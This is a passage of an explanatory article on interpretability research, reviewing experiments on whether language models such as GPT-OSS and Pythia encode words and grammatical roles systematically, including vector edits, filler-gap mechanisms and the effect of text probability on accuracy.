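The researchers, including Smolensky, first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They used roles that count a letter's position from both ends of the list. Using the equation's vectors, the networks averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy for the worst combination of design and task, and over 99 per cent for all the others. When the researchers gave every letter the same role, which amounts to plain addition, the results were poor. This worked fairly well only for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

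They then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each model, they examined the vector for the full stop, since by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, and then gave that network the vector produced by the equation instead. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", with the roles of subject, verb and object, the reconstruction was perfect for all seven models.

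For more varied sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on syntax, even when the separate network had to produce a syntactic tree. The representation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order. The experiment also leaves open whether the language models themselves use this structure, because the separate network did the reconstruction.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

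McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses such structure by studying GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, on six tasks in four domains.

| Domain | Task | Example | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out the result | 7 + −6 × 3 | Over 96% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows | "No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters." | 76% |
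| Code | Predict what a function returns | Add "Q" to the start of a list | Over 96% |
| Language | Make a sentence passive | "The spy helped the poet" | 94% |
| Language | Change past tense to present | "The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the lawyer" | Over 96% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a question | "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician" | Over 96% |

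The last task includes sentences, like the one in the table, that distinguish the main-auxiliary rule from the first-auxiliary rule.

This time they replaced the model's vectors in every layer, for every part of the prompt that varied between questions. With the best set of roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks. The equation only describes how the model represents a question, so GPT-OSS still had to compute the answer.

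In the best set of roles, each word's vector contains that word and all the earlier ones, and each role specifies the position of the contained word and the position of the word the vector belongs to. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, at the object noun". Roles that let each vector contain only its own word did worse. Roles based only on word order also did worse, though they came close on the language tasks.

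### Moving "clever"

Because the equation is a sum, we can subtract one part and add another. To turn "The spy helped the clever poet" into "The clever spy helped the poet", we subtract "clever" in the role of the object's adjective and add it in the role of the subject's adjective. McCoy and colleagues did this at every word whose vector should change, and checked whether GPT-OSS then answered as if it had been given the second sentence. In the tense task, moving an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89.2 per cent of the time, and moving a relative clause 95.8 per cent.

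Across 31 kinds of edit in the four domains, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. In arithmetic, for example, an edit that changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 would change the model's answer from −14 to −34.

They also tried editing only the vector of the word they wanted to change. This was nearly enough to replace the word with another, but it often failed to move the word to a different position. The model evidently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and spreads information about structure over the vectors of many words.

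An edit that moves an adjective might only change its place in the word order. To check this, they compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

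If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. In pairs like this one, with prepositional phrases, the right edit succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time and the swapped edit at most 7 per cent. In pairs with relative clauses, the swapped edit succeeded up to 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS therefore seems to use sentence structure, but in some constructions it also relies on word order.

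### Pairs withheld from the equation

The equation could also imitate separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", so the results so far don't rule them out. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations while fitting the equation. For example, they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then tested it on sentences in which it was. If the network had an unrelated vector for every combination, the other sentences couldn't be used to predict the missing one. Similarly, a speaker who has memorised Evans's language as a list can't work out a missing sentence from the others.

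If a sentence has *n* withheld pairs, someone who knows which words are left over but not where they go has a one in *n*! chance of guessing correctly, or one in two for two pairs and one in 24 for four. The equation did clearly better than this for sentences with several withheld pairs in all seven language models, and in five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, the exception being arithmetic. As a check, the researchers built artificial networks with and without systematic binding, and the equation could predict the withheld pairs only in the networks that had it.

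This tests the network's code, not its ability to handle new combinations. GPT-OSS had surely been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as a subject, so the combination was new only to the equation. The networks that failed on "hedgehog" in the COGS test could therefore have had equally systematic codes for the combinations in their training data.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". But word2vec looks up each word in a table, so if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training could not have put its vector in the right place.

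### One mechanism for several constructions

Linguists have long suspected that some constructions that look different share a rule. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") have fillers and gaps too. A model that has learned to link fillers to gaps should assign high probability to a full stop after "I know who the man liked", but to a word like "him" after "I know that the man liked".

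Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a shared mechanism in three Pythia models. They took the vector *s* from a sentence with a gap and the vector *b* from a matching sentence without one, and copied a single feature from *s* to *b*:

new vector = b + ((s − b) · a) a

They replace the part of *b* that lies along the direction *a*, which has length 1, with the matching part of *s*. For example, if *a* is (1, 0), *s* is (7, 1) and *b* is (2, 5), the new vector is (7, 5). They trained *a* to make the model expect a gap in one construction or several, then tested it on another.

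Across seven constructions, the copied feature often made the model predict a gap in constructions not used in the training. It had much less effect on two control tasks, including choosing between "is" and "are". For rare constructions, the model seemed to use the mechanism of similar common ones. Relative clauses, the most common of the seven, shared relatively little with the others, which Boguraev and colleagues attribute to grammatical differences between them.

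The transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), although this difference isn't part of standard accounts of the rule. It was also weak between sentences with one clause and sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". A direction trained on one-clause sentences was effective up to "nurse", lost most of its effect at "said", and partly recovered by "liked".

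*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) looked for the components responsible for processing seven syntactic constructions. The method, which requires no training, replaces the output of one component at a time with that component's output for a matching sentence. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three attention heads stood out across all seven constructions. Questions about capital cities, used as a control, produced a different pattern.

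They then made these three heads' output up to 1.5 times as strong. The model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved or stayed the same, including for kinds of gap they hadn't used to find the heads. The model also got better at making verbs agree with distant subjects, so the heads may have a more general role in linking distant words.

Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism for "any" and "ever" across the contexts where these words can occur, which include questions and positions after "no" or "if". Different model components mattered in different contexts. The models may have failed to learn a single rule, but linguists disagree about whether one rule covers all these contexts.

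Pythia models learn from far more text than children hear. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, used the method with a trained direction on a small model trained on about 100 million words, including some speech to children. They compared questions ("What did the student make?") with the much rarer topicalization ("This robot, the student made"). The table shows how far the copied feature shifted the model towards predicting a gap. The scale is logarithmic, with 0 meaning no effect, and they count anything above 8 as strong.

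| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The two constructions share something even in this model, but the effect is stronger within a construction than between them. After 10 million words, the effect was only about 3. Children have heard that many words sometime between the ages of two and five, yet they show signs of understanding fillers and gaps at 18 months.

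A gap isn't allowed everywhere, so a shared mechanism also needs limits. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared people's ratings of 33 such patterns with the behaviour of 25 language models, finding correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. In three of the models, they trained a direction on ordinary questions and tested it on these sentences. The more readily a model accepted a gap, the better the direction worked. The models therefore seem to use the same mechanism here as in ordinary questions, but partly block it, to a degree that depends on the words.

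### Could the methods create the structure they find?

All these researchers decided in advance what to look for, and an equation or a direction with many adjustable numbers might fit a network that has no such structure. The equation is less flexible than it may seem, however. With roles that count from the left, it has to satisfy conditions such as

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

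because the contributions of Q and S cancel out. Nothing forces a network's own vectors to do this, and equations with these roles matched the list-reversing networks badly. Extra adjustable numbers didn't guarantee success either. McCoy and colleagues tried 729 roles based on neighbouring letters, and these did worse than 21 roles based on position from both ends.

The method reveals much less about which roles a network uses. If the equation succeeds, it contains all the information the network relies on, but it may also include distinctions the network doesn't make. For example, an equation that counts positions from both ends could perfectly match a network that counts only from the left. The researchers also wrote the roles for each of GPT-OSS's tasks by hand and used the same roles in every layer, although different layers probably encode different things.

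The trained directions are more open to the objection. Kumon and Yanaka trained some on sentences with one vocabulary and tested them on sentences with another, where they often failed to work. Replacing whole components gave consistent results with both vocabularies. So the evidence for a shared filler-gap mechanism doesn't depend on trained directions, but we should be cautious about exact strengths, including those in the table above.

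### Is it a common cause?

Moving "clever" shows that GPT-OSS uses the parts of its code, and the withheld pairs show that the same parts recur in many sentences. These results don't quite establish the single internal cause that Davies requires for tacit knowledge, because the edit changes the model's activity for one sentence and leaves the network itself unchanged. To test for a common cause, we would also have to change whatever produces the code and see whether every sentence changed accordingly.

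Strengthening three attention heads comes closer, because it alters the network for every sentence. The change affected several filler-gap constructions together, as we would expect if they share a cause. But it also affected subject-verb agreement, which most grammars treat as a separate rule. So the network may not have the one-to-one match between internal causes and grammatical rules that Davies's account requires.

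The filler-gap mechanism probably meets Budding's looser standard, which allows exceptions, in sentences with one clause. The case is weaker for deeper sentences, because the trained direction lost most of its effect when "the nurse said that" added just one level of depth. Boguraev and colleagues wonder how consistent a mechanism must be before we call it a rule. They point out that people's behaviour also varies, so imperfect transfer might reflect a rule that is fuzzy in people too.

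### When the words are improbable

"Embers of Autoregression" (2024), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, found that language models do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one correct answer. One such task was decoding a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was probable text, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. If a model were applying a rule to symbols, the probability of the symbols shouldn't matter.

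*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this was predicted from the training task, using Bayes' rule. The probability that a model gives an answer depends on how well the answer fits the question and on how probable the answer is as text. Suppose a model is decoding a message and its decoding is slightly unreliable, so that the coded message favours the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If the wrong answer is 100 times more probable as English, the model will favour it by 5 to 1. If the decoding were perfectly reliable, the probability of the text would make no difference.

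Later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It was much more accurate than earlier models, but it still did better, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was probable. GPT-4 and o1 are far behind the models of late 2026, so we can't infer from these results how large the effect is now.

The effect doesn't contradict the experiments on GPT-OSS, because a network can have a systematic code and still use it in a way that depends on probability. But those experiments were unlikely to reveal the effect, because they mostly used interchangeable words, such as names of occupations, so "The spy helped the poet" was about as plausible as "The poet helped the spy". A good further test would be to move "clever" into a position where it makes the sentence very unlikely and see whether the edit still works 98 per cent of the time.

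Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning in language models. They add that people have a similar weakness, since world knowledge affects both people's and models' judgements of whether an argument is logically valid.

### Describing a network in symbolic terms

Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level and neural networks at the algorithmic level, using a distinction made by the neuroscientist David Marr. At the computational level, we describe the problem a system has to solve, and at the algorithmic level, we describe the representations and processes it uses to solve it. For a calculator, the rules of addition belong to the computational level, and the way it stores and carries digits to the algorithmic level.

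If McCoy and colleagues are right, symbols also have a place at the algorithmic level, because words and roles describe the representations inside GPT-OSS and not just its task. Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, had already called for research on how networks represent symbols internally. They expected the answer to lie between a network that simply implements a symbol system and one so different that symbols don't help describe it.

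McCoy and colleagues think their results fit Smolensky's version of that middle position. Their best evidence comes from the full stops. The separate network that reconstructed sentences was trained on GPT-OSS's own vectors, and it got 71 per cent of the varied sentences exactly right from those in the model's middle layer. With the equation's vectors instead, it got 96 per cent right. The natural explanation is that the model's vectors contain the structure along with noise, which the equation removes.

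It isn't clear whether everything the equation leaves out is noise. Some of it might help a model combine strict rules with looser judgements about what people are likely to mean. If so, a purely symbolic description would miss part of what makes the model good at language. These experiments can't settle this, because a simple program with explicit rules could do all the tasks perfectly.
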